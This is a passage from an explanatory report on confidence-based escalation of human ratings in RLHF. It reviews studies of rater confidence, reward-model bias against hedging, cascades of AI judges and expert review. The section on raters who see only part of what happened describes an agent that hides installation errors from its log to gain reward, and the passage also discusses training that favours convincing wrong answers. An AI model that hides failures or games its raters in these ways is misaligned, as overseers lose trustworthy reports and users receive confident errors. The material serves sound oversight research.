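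In the fallacy study, all the comments came from people with AI assistance, but the researchers varied what they told participants about the source. They told one group that a person had written the comments, another that an AI had, two more that a person and an AI had written them together, and a fifth nothing at all. When participants believed that a person had written a fallacious comment, they gave it an average of 3.35 for logic, compared with 2.40 when they had no information about the author. The label made them much more lenient towards bad reasoning, but their confidence hardly differed, at 3.79 with the label and 3.82 with no information.

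Raters usually know that they are judging a model's work, so the participants most like them are those who believed that an AI had written the comments. These participants rated fallacious comments 2.53 on average and sound ones 3.81, which shows that they noticed many of the flaws. Their confidence, measured on a five-point scale, was only 0.05 points lower for the fallacious comments, a difference small enough to be chance. Only the group that knew nothing about the author had a statistically reliable gap in confidence, of 0.11 points.

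The conditions also encouraged doubt, because participants had read a short introduction to logical fallacies, half the comments contained a fallacy, and nobody had trained a model to make the comments persuasive to raters. The comparison between types of fallacy relies on averages, so it can't show whether the participants who missed a fallacy were the ones who felt unsure.

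## Why does training favour errors that raters do not doubt?

Routing changes which outputs training rewards, so it also affects which mistakes the model makes later. A wrong answer that a rater doubts usually loses its reward on review, so the model learns to produce fewer like it. But the model goes on producing the kinds of wrong answers that raters confidently approve, because those keep their reward. Over time, the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones that raters don't doubt. This can happen even if the model knows nothing about raters, because training reinforces answers that score well.

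### A toy model of selection

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best compromise between that penalty and the reward. Applied to kinds of output, it becomes:

$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$$

β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. After the multiplication, the shares must be rescaled to add up to 100%.

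The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 50% of a model's wrong outputs are obviously wrong, 30% leave raters in doubt, and 20% are convincing. The reward is the chance that an output's final label is "accept", and β is 0.3. Raters accept half of the doubted errors and 95% of the convincing ones. With routing, a reviewer judges the doubted errors instead and accepts only 5% of them.

| Kind of wrong output | Share before training | Reward without routing | Share after training | Reward with routing | Share after training |
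|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious | 50% | 0 | 7% | 0 | 9% |
| Doubted | 30% | 0.5 | 23% | 0.05 | 6% |
| Convincing | 20% | 0.95 | 69% | 0.95 | 85% |

As the developer wants, routing makes doubted errors fall to 6% of all wrong outputs instead of 23%. Convincing errors reach 85% instead of 69%, but only because there are fewer errors of other kinds.

Now suppose that half of all outputs are correct before training and earn 0.95, the same reward as convincing errors. Training raises the correct share to 78% without routing and 81% with it. Routing does not raise the reward for convincing errors, which still earn the same as correct outputs, so in both cases the model produces one convincing error for every five correct outputs, as it did before training.

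Routing can even make convincing errors rarer if raters also doubt some of the correct outputs, because reviewers then restore the reward those outputs deserve. Suppose raters initially doubted two-fifths of the correct outputs, and review raised the reward for those outputs from 0.5 to 0.95. Convincing errors would then make up 16% of all outputs after training with routing, compared with 20% without it.

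After training with routing, the router captures a smaller share of the remaining errors. In this example, raters doubt 44% of their false approvals before training, so routing captures that share. After training, it captures about 4%. A developer who measured the capture rate on the original model's outputs would greatly overestimate the rate after training.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) applies a similar idea to a reward model's own uncertainty, subtracting a penalty from the score when the model is uncertain. The penalty should discourage outputs unlike any the model has learned to score. But an output with a high score and little uncertainty keeps nearly all its reward, even if it is wrong.

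Suppressing one fault in a model can encourage another. Hedging takes extra words, so a penalty on long answers also discourages hedging. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama 3.2 model with such a penalty, its average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but its stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (the area under the curve fell from 0.72 to 0.65).

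Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so ordinary RLHF didn't cause the change in this experiment. Routing also differs from a length penalty because it corrects labels instead of penalising a surface feature. The experiment is a reason to look for a shift in errors after routing, but it doesn't show that one will happen.

### The monitoring trap

A developer who uses routing will probably track how many ratings fall below the confidence threshold. A drop in that number could mean that the model is making fewer mistakes or that its mistakes are more convincing. In this invented example with 1,000 outputs, raters doubt only wrong outputs.

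| | Correct | Obvious errors | Doubted errors | Convincing errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 600 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| After training, if the model is better | 750 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| After training, if the model is more convincing | 600 | 100 | 50 | 250 |

In both cases, escalations fall from 200 to 50 and confident approvals rise from 700 to 850. The reviewers see the same number of errors and the developer saves the same amount of money. The models differ only in the share of confident approvals that are wrong, which is 12% in the first case and 29% in the second. The second case is a realistic worry, since Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised approval while barely changing correctness.

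Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result about attempts to correct a reward model's biases. Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of outputs. The researchers show that no score from that set can be used to distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or went too far, even if the developer knows the true quality of every output in the set. In their proof, the same correction passes the same test but has different effects on four different starting models. The effect depends on which outputs a model produces after training on the changed reward, and developers can't determine that from the fixed set.

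The researchers also prove that a developer can distinguish these cases by comparing the outputs of models trained with and without the fix. The comparison must cover true quality and any other features that training might exploit, such as length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all of this. For routing, this means that the gold labels a developer used to set the threshold soon go out of date, so the developer needs new ones for the current model's outputs, including those that raters confidently approved.

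### Raters who see only part of what happened

Errors are easier to miss when raters can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In one example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its graphics chips. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of it. The rater then can't tell whether the CUDA installation failed or the agent stopped after installing the drivers.

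| What happened | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---:|
| Both installations succeeded | Two successes | 11 |
| The agent stopped after the drivers | One success | 1 |
| CUDA failed and the error is visible | One success and an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | One success | −4 − r |

The r in the last row is the extra harm of hiding a failure. Let p be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden error when the log shows one success and nothing else. They value such a log at the average of the two possibilities, and hiding pays if that average is higher than the value of a visible error:

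$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\,(-4-r) > -4 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

If r is 5, the agent gets more reward by hiding errors than by reporting them whenever the rater's suspicion is below 50%. For example, a rater who is 40% suspicious values the log with hidden errors at −3, which is still higher than the −4 for an honest failure. In simulations, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the formula predicted.

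Lang and colleagues don't include a second reviewer, but their example is easy to extend to one. If raters escalated every verdict held with less than 75% confidence to an expert who could see the full record, the expert would review the log whenever suspicion was above 25%. The expert would value a hidden failure at −9, so hiding would no longer be advantageous. Routing would therefore narrow the range in which hiding is advantageous from any suspicion below 50% to suspicion of 25% or less, but would change nothing within that smaller range.

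Their general theorem follows from a simple identity. Averaged over everything a model does, the value that raters perceive is the true value, plus the amount by which they overestimate some outcomes, minus the amount by which they underestimate others:

$$\text{perceived value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

RLHF maximises perceived value. Suppose no behaviour is both truly the best and the best-looking. The best-looking behaviour then has a higher perceived value but a lower true value than the truly best one, so it must increase overestimation, reduce underestimation, or do both. The researchers call the first "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification", because the model gives up real value to make its good work visible. This theorem assumes that what happened completely determines what the rater sees.

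Making raters more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 20% chance of success. Attempting it is worth −1 on average and stopping after the drivers is worth 1, so the agent should stop. But if r is 5, a rater who is 60% suspicious values the resulting log at −5, and training teaches the agent to attempt the installation with its errors visible. Telling raters to distrust every gap in a record could therefore make the agent do worse work that is easier to check.

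The gap between perceived and true value disappears if raters reason perfectly and know exactly how the model behaves, including how often it hides errors. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but their main analysis makes the opposite mistake by assuming that raters' beliefs stay fixed. Real raters could become more suspicious as they learned what the model does. The theorem also describes the result of perfect training on unlimited comparisons, so it shows which behaviour training favours but not how closely a real model will match it.

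### How training removes hedges

The wording of an answer also affects whether people doubt it. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 25 people saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries and only the first words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on about 90% of the answers that began emphatically and nearly as many of those that began with a plain statement, but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

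The researchers also gave nine language models four-option multiple-choice questions. Emphatic answers were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged answers. If raters react as the study's participants did, hedges help routing by making raters doubt the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

RLHF tends to remove this cue. In preference data used to train an open reward model, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so annotators were marking down hedges more than rewarding bold claims. The difference in hedging was small, and the texts also differed in content, so some hedged texts may have been rejected because they were worse.

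The reward model trained on these data had a much stronger preference, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If the scores work as in the preference formula given earlier, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording means the model would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also found that, across several biases, the preferences of reward models and AI judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Even perfect routing of human ratings might not preserve hedges, because the reward model can learn to penalise them more than the raters do.

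Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested stated confidence more directly. They attached high or low confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence versions, even when people had rejected the answer. Models trained with RLHF mostly reported confidence near the top of the scale, while their predecessors used a wider range.

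The bias has persisted in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including some of the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the researchers hedged the correct answer instead, the models' accuracy at scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *BiasReducer* (2026) still lists hedging among the reward-model biases to correct.

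However, not every expression of uncertainty loses reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) lists "quantified uncertainty" among six features that one reward model may favour for superficial reasons. A precise-looking margin of error might make an answer seem more careful, even if the model that wrote the answer made it up.

AI judges also favour confident answers over hedged ones, which matters if a developer uses them as raters or reviewers. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), an AI judge preferred the stronger of two models in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to that model's answers. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that AI models scoring job interviews gave confident answers an average of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61.

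Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing the part of each reward model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones. The models then tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they would have got wrong and direct answers on questions they would have got right. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

Leng and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer high stated confidence in answers that raters had chosen and low stated confidence in answers they had rejected. This made the resulting models better calibrated and needed no gold labels. But it treats the raters' choices as correct, so if raters chose a convincing error, the method would teach the reward model to prefer that error stated with high confidence.

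### Where the argument breaks down

Training favours convincing errors over correct answers only if the errors earn more reward, for instance because the correct answers contain hedges. Selection against doubted errors therefore doesn't always leave a model with many convincing ones. If correct outputs earned 0.85 in the toy model instead of 0.95, training would increase the number of convincing errors per correct output by 40%.

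Training can reward only what the model produces, so it also matters how easily the model can find each kind of output. On an easy question, the model may find the correct answer more readily than a false one backed by a consistent argument, but on a hard question the convincing error may be easier to find. This fits the re-run of the question-answering experiment by Chandna and colleagues, where accuracy rose to 72% once the model could read the whole story.

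Light training favours convincing errors only slightly. With β at 3 instead of 0.3, and no routing, convincing errors in the toy model would rise only from 20% to 24% of wrong outputs. With β at 0.1, they would reach 98%. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, but these results suggest that the longer developers train against the same reward model, the more often they should check for convincing errors.

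Reviewers can also reduce the reward for convincing errors by checking some confident ratings. If they checked a random fifth of them in the toy model and were right 95% of the time, the average reward for a convincing error would fall from 0.95 to 0.77. Training would then leave about 45% fewer convincing errors per correct output.

The toy model also assumes that correcting doubted errors has no effect on the scores of convincing ones, but a real reward model generalises from its examples. If reviewers often rejected invented statistics that raters had doubted, the reward model might learn to mark down more believable invented statistics too, or only the clumsy ones. How much routing helps depends a good deal on which of these happens, and the toy model can't predict that.

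Raters might also learn from experience, but Zhou and colleagues found limits to this. In another part of their study, people answered 50 questions with an AI's help and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. One group met five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. On the questions where the AI's wording matched its accuracy, this group made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% in a group whose AI had been too cautious. The first group had also begun to rely more often on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. Raters who never learn which of their approvals were mistaken would have even less information to learn from.

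A model can also make confident errors that training didn't select for. One model in the same study wrote that it was confident the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam. The capital is Dodoma, so this is the same kind of mistake as naming Sydney as Australia's capital. A model can learn it from ordinary text, and a rater who believes the same thing will approve the answer without hesitation. Finding such errors after RLHF therefore doesn't prove that RLHF caused them. A developer would have to compare the model with the version from before RLHF on the same questions.

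## Has routing by confidence worked on AI outputs?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the full scheme, in which raters' own confidence determines which labels get a second review and a model is then trained on the corrected labels. The closest experiments route by an AI's confidence instead. In the best of them, this method found errors about three times as well as chance but missed more than half of them.

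Data from the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues could test raters' confidence more directly. Raters could rate their confidence in each verdict on a four-level scale, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but the researchers left these reports out of their analysis. The first wave alone produced about 10,500 ratings of sentences with gold labels. If most raters filled in the scale, those ratings would show how many mistakes raters made at each level of confidence.

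*CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models that score music, reports raters' confidence. Raters chose which of two pieces followed the instructions better and which had better musical quality. Their average confidence was about 3.7 for each judgement when the same piece won both, but 3.2 for instructions and 3.3 for quality when different pieces won. Routing by confidence would therefore have escalated more of the pairs with split winners, and an expert can't settle that trade-off. The comparison also has no gold labels, so it can't show whether the less confident raters were wrong more often.

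### When people check what an AI doubts

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the gold label. The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro as an AI rater. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

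The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. They set the confidence threshold at 0.62, which, with 33 usable runs, falls between a 20 to 13 split (0.61) and a 21 to 12 split (0.64).

This measure reflects how consistent the AI rater's judgements are, rather than whether they are correct, as human confidence does in Koriat's account. If the AI rater misreads a source in the same way on every run, its confidence is 100%.

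The researchers hired 475 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to rate sentences without AI help. The raters had to be generally competent but didn't need fact-checking skills. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same majority vote, which is still below the AI.) When the researchers replaced the AI's verdict with the human majority wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain over the AI alone was small but statistically significant (p = 0.012).

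At this threshold, 280 sentences (15% of the total) went to people. The published percentages are enough to estimate how many errors lay on each side of the threshold.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's errors | Errors by the human majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 111 (39.5%) | 80 (28.7%) |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 125 (7.6%) | 292 (17.8%) |
| All | 1,918 | 236 (12.3%) | 372 (19.4%) |

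The capture rate was 111 out of 236, or 47%. A random 15% of the sentences would have contained about 34 of the AI's errors, so the AI's confidence was a useful guide to where it was wrong. Human review helped only because the sentences were chosen by confidence. People were less accurate than the AI on the whole set, so having them review 280 random sentences would have lowered overall accuracy to about 86.7%.

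The AI's 125 confident errors never reached a reviewer, so accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5% even if the reviewers had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly. Sending more sentences to the same reviewers wouldn't have solved this. If they had reviewed every sentence, their majority vote would have been wrong on 292 of the sentences that the AI rated confidently, compared with the AI's 125 errors. Catching those 125 would take better reviewers or another way of finding the errors.

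Human review reduced the number of wrong verdicts from 111 to 80, a net reduction of 31. At this wave's average speed of about 25 ratings an hour, rating the 280 sentences would have taken around 61 hours, or about two hours for each error removed. The actual time was probably longer, because the sentences that the AI was unsure about were also harder for people.

The 89.3% may also be a slight overestimate. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among those that gave the highest accuracy on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to confirm it. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

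### What helped the reviewers

The AI rater had already searched for evidence on every sentence, so the researchers tried showing some of its work to the people reviewing the uncertain sentences. They ran ten experiments with about 72 people in each. Participants worked unaided in one experiment, saw different parts of the AI's output in eight, and saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts in the other.

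Showing people the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people working unaided. Search results without the selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%), and the opposing arguments may have slightly reduced accuracy (64.9%).

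Dividing the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right helps explain why. The table uses the reported accuracies to estimate what would happen if one person reviewed each sentence.

| What the reviewer saw | AI errors corrected, out of 111 | Correct AI verdicts overturned, out of 169 | Net errors removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing from the AI | 68 | 49 | 19 |
| Search results and quotations | 71 | 35 | 36 |
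| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 50 | 24 | 26 |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict had the highest accuracy when the AI was right, at 86%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about 45%, compared with 61.5% for people working unaided. They relied too much on the AI and missed many of the errors that routing was meant to catch. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a search can turn up useful evidence even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

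Showing the AI's confidence didn't prevent this over-reliance. The AI's confidence was 62% or less for every sentence in this group, so people who saw the figure could tell it was low. They still did significantly worse than unaided reviewers when the verdict was wrong, even if they saw only the verdict and the confidence figure. Experts who are sent doubtful ratings might also over-rely on the first rater's verdict if they can see it, though this experiment tested only verdicts from an AI.

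Offering a bonus for accuracy made little difference. The researchers offered some groups a bonus worth their full hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided reviewers scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, which isn't a significant difference. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, they scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, although the evidence for this improvement is borderline (p = 0.049). The bonus didn't stop people from following wrong AI verdicts that came with reasoning.

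The researchers then repeated the condition with search results and quotations, and collected enough ratings to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. That was close to the 93.5% ceiling, so further help for reviewers could have raised accuracy only slightly at this threshold.

The quotations explain only part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. People from the earlier experiments could take part again, so many raters had already practised the task, whereas the 89.3% came from the first wave. In a third wave, with raters who had more practice, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Using their majority votes for the uncertain sentences gave 90.3% overall with no AI help.

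Showing practised raters the quotations did not measurably help them, and overall accuracy with the quotations was 90.5%. When these raters saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who finds that a form of assistance helps new raters would therefore need to test it again as those raters gain experience. Routing still worked in this wave, and the best threshold was never above 0.75 with any kind of help the researchers tried.

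### When a reward model asks for help

Routing can also happen while a model is being trained, without any people involved. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) combined a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a slower AI model that reasons before judging. The reward model compared two answers at a time. If its uncertainty was above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decided which was better.

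The researchers separated two kinds of uncertainty that a single percentage would combine. A reward model may give two answers similar scores because people would disagree about which is better, and a stronger judge then adds little. The answers may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, which makes its scores unreliable, and a stronger judge might then do better. The researchers sent pairs of answers to the stronger judge based only on the second kind of uncertainty, which they estimated from how far a pair lay from the training examples.

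On two public tests of reward models, they compared this with sending the judge the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | No judge | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs | Judge on every pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 9% | 87.3 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench | 43% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
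| RM-Bench | 11% | 68.0 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending 9% of the pairs to the judge brought 38% of the improvement possible from sending them all. On RM-Bench, sending 11% brought only 18%. RM-Bench's answers are designed to mislead reward models with style. On its hardest pairs, where a subtle difference in content competes with a distracting style, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Routing 11% of all pairs raised that to 49.2%, although the judge could have got 78.9% of the hard pairs right. At that level of routing, the reward model's uncertainty was too low to trigger a review for most of its mistakes on these pairs.

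Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. On RewardBench, the run that sent it the most uncertain 24% of pairs took 540 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for the same number of random pairs. A developer who budgets for human review using the average time per item may likewise underestimate how long uncertain items will take.

Xu and colleagues then used the combined system for RLHF, which is the closest thing to a test of routing inside feedback training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 20,000 prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares models' answers. The model won 28.1% of comparisons when trained with the reward model alone and 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs during training. Sending DeepSeek-R1 about as many random pairs gave 28.5%.

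These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. With a smaller budget, the model trained with random routing won only 26.5% of comparisons, less than with no judge at all, though there is no obvious reason why occasional help from a better judge would do harm. The tests also measured which answers an AI judge preferred, so they can't show whether the trained model gave fewer convincing wrong answers. The researchers mention sending the most uncertain pairs to people, but only as future work.

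### Choosing which labels to correct or keep

A reward model can help find bad labels even if nobody reports any doubt. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on preference labels from an AI model, then ranked the pairs by how strongly its scores supported each label. A label that conflicts with the patterns in the rest of the data ends up near the bottom.

People checked pairs from the lower part of the ranking. At the very bottom, where the reward model scored the answer labelled as worse far above the other, the researchers simply reversed the label. They then retrained the reward model on the corrected data and repeated the process. On one dataset of chatbot answers and one of summaries, this method matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work.

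With human raters, the same method could catch a confident error if it was unusual, such as one rater approving a kind of answer that others reject. It would probably miss an error that most raters make, because the reward model would learn that error as normal. The experiment couldn't have revealed this problem because it used the original human labels as the correct answers.

A cheaper approach is to keep the confident labels and discard the rest. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tried this when using a very small AI model's labels to train a larger model. On the paper's measure of accuracy, the larger model averaged 70.0% when trained on the most confident 30% of labels, 66.7% on all of them, and 65.7% on human labels. In OpenAI's summary project, by contrast, the reward model got worse when the researchers left out labels that human raters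 were unsure of. The two projects differed in too many ways to tell whether the source of the confidence explains the different results, but filtering that works with an AI's confidence may not work with people's.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

A threshold is easier to defend if the developer can put a limit on the errors that pass it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to do this for AI judges that compare two answers. The developer chooses a maximum rate of disagreement with people, α, and looks for a confidence threshold λ that satisfies:

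$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1-\alpha$$

To find λ, the developer needs a calibration set, which is a sample of comparisons that people have already judged. The developer starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, the developer counts how many of the judge's verdicts clear the threshold and how many of those disagree with people, then calculates the highest true rate of disagreement reasonably compatible with these counts. λ is the last threshold before this upper limit exceeds α.

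Suppose the developer will accept 10% disagreement and wants to be 95% sure of staying below it. If 100 verdicts clear the threshold, at most four of them may disagree with people. Five disagreements would be a rate of only 5%, but a judge with a true rate slightly above 10% could produce that result by luck. If fewer than 29 verdicts clear the threshold, even complete agreement isn't enough.

The full method in *Trust or Escalate* starts with a cheap judge and moves to more expensive ones when confidence is too low. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the comparison gets no verdict. On a set of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A simpler rule based on GPT-4's confidence gave verdicts on 89.6% of comparisons but met the target in only 42% of the splits.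 Raising the full method's target to 95% cut the share of comparisons with a verdict to 28.9%.

The system can judge more comparisons when its confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its confidence in its verdicts on general chatbot answers, the area under the curve, which measures this separation, was 0.55, barely better than guessing. It rose to 0.72 when they simulated a panel of raters. They showed GPT-4 a few judgements from one person, asked for its verdict, repeated this with examples from other people, and used the level of agreement among the verdicts as the confidence score.

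This guarantee concerns agreement with people, so it doesn't protect against outputs that mislead most people. If the majority approves a wrong answer and the judge does too, the method counts that as a success. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) avoids this problem by checking verdicts on factual questions against reference answers. If its AI judge is unsure of a verdict, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still unsure, it gives no verdict and marks the case for human review, though the researchers didn't carry out that review.

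The mathematical guarantee requires the calibration data and the later cases to be independent samples from the same source. RLHF breaks this assumption because training changes the outputs that raters see, so the guarantee holds only if the developer recalibrates as training goes on.

Trying many thresholds also weakens the guarantee, because one of them may look safe by luck. *Trust or Escalate* addresses this by testing the thresholds in a fixed order. Badshah and colleagues search many pairs of thresholds for the one that accepts the most cases. Their basic proof covers only a pair chosen in advance, so they also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

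A threshold can miss its target even without a change of source. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, tested a small open model that answers set questions about invoices, customer service, security alerts and the records of AI agents. He fixed his analysis plan before fitting any thresholds. Accepting only confident answers gave 6.5 to 7.6 percentage points more accuracy than accepting the same number at random. But more than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, which missed the target, and the errors included confident mistakes about security. The same thing happened when he retrained the model on cleaner data. His gold labels came from another AI model, so "wrong" means disagreeing with that model.

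### Confidence that fails on a whole task

A confidence score can work on most tasks and fail completely on one. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial AI model that picks from a list of labels and gives a probability for each. The test covered 18 labelling tasks with 7,977 items in total, and the paper's main results use 15 of the tasks.

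Jev cost very little to run, so it was tested as the first stage of a cascade that kept its confident labels and sent the rest to a larger model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the second stage and a confidence threshold of 0.8, the cascade's accuracy on the median task was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost. With the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, the cascade was more accurate than Haiku alone (63.9% compared with 62.2%) at 27% of the cost. It could beat Haiku because the two models made different mistakes, as people and the AI rater did in the fact-checking study.

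Results varied widely between the tasks behind these medians. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 97.5% of the time on figurative language but only 61.1% of the time when predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic. The worst case was judging empathy in conversations where people support one another. Jev gave 78% of those items a confidence of at least 0.9, and 38% of those high-confidence judgements were right, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task.

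If a developer had escalated the other 22% of the empathy items, the reviewers would have seen only about 24% of the errors, hardly more than they would have seen in a random sample of that size. The cascade would have looked cheap and efficient because it passed most items without review.

Ibrahim and Zaki couldn't predict where this would happen. Before the main tests, they expected Jev's confidence to be unusually poor on Indian English dialect, but its calibration there was the best of all 22 models in their main comparison. None of the five task features they examined, such as the number of possible labels, explained where Jev's accuracy fell furthest behind the best model.

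Confidence figures also varied in quality between models. GPT-4's stated confidence was of little use in the 2024 study, but figures from three recent Claude models were better calibrated than Jev's built-in probabilities on the median task. Many other language models were still badly overconfident, so a developer can't assume that a newer judge's confidence is reliable.

The researchers recommend checking confidence against a small set of gold labels for each kind of judgement before relying on any threshold. Very few labels would be enough to detect a failure as large as the one on empathy. In a random sample of 50 items with a confidence of at least 0.9, about 31 of Jev's answers would have been wrong, whereas its stated confidence implied no more than five.

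## What can experts, critique models and verification tools add?

Escalation improves a label only if the second reviewer has something the rater lacked, such as knowledge of the subject, more time, a list of possible flaws or the result of a test. An expert who reads the same persuasive answer under the same time limit may approve it too. The reviewer's error rate, h in the routing formula, therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer can see and do.

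### Experts

Experience can help reviewers catch errors that others miss. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited AI-drafted notes. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. A single case is weak evidence, but it is an example of the kind of error that specialist knowledge can catch.

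Experts don't always check things that a non-expert could check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists designed tests for AI systems that answer scholarly questions. One specialist noticed that a system didn't recognize that two states were mutually exclusive, but most didn't check whether the citations were accurate.

The best recent measurement of how well experts check AI outputs comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which studied long research reports that AI systems write after searching the literature. Each expert had PhD-level training and proposed six questions in a field where they had published. They then picked the three resulting reports they felt surest about and labelled 40 claims in each. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers had put an error, such as a reversed cause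 or a missing qualification, into four out of five of these test claims and left the rest true.

The experts got only 60.8% of the hidden tests right, even though they knew they had to pass them to get full pay. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. If the score counted only whether an expert accepted or rejected each claim, the experts must have accepted between 24% and 49% of the planted errors.

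The same experts were much more accurate when they settled disputes. Over four rounds, increasingly capable AI agents checked the claims and submitted evidence whenever they disagreed with the current label. An expert then decided whether this evidence or the existing justification was stronger. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 90.9%.

Auditing may not account for all of this rise, because the experts also saw the claims repeatedly and had help from better agents. The expert also sees only the claims that an agent disputes, so auditing can miss errors in the rest. Even so, a developer who escalates a rating would do well to send the expert a specific question with evidence, rather than the output alone.

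The main drawback of expert review is the time it takes. Huang and colleagues note that a single claim can take hours to verify and that a report may contain hundreds. The work can become much harder even slightly outside an expert's own field, so second opinions from equally qualified people are often impractical.

Developers can also choose reviewers by testing them. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers tested 230 crowdworkers by comparing the errors they marked in generated text with gold labels. To qualify for the main task, workers had to score above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises with errors found and falls with false alarms. About 50 qualified, and the task paid an average of £10.70 an hour, far less than a specialist would charge.

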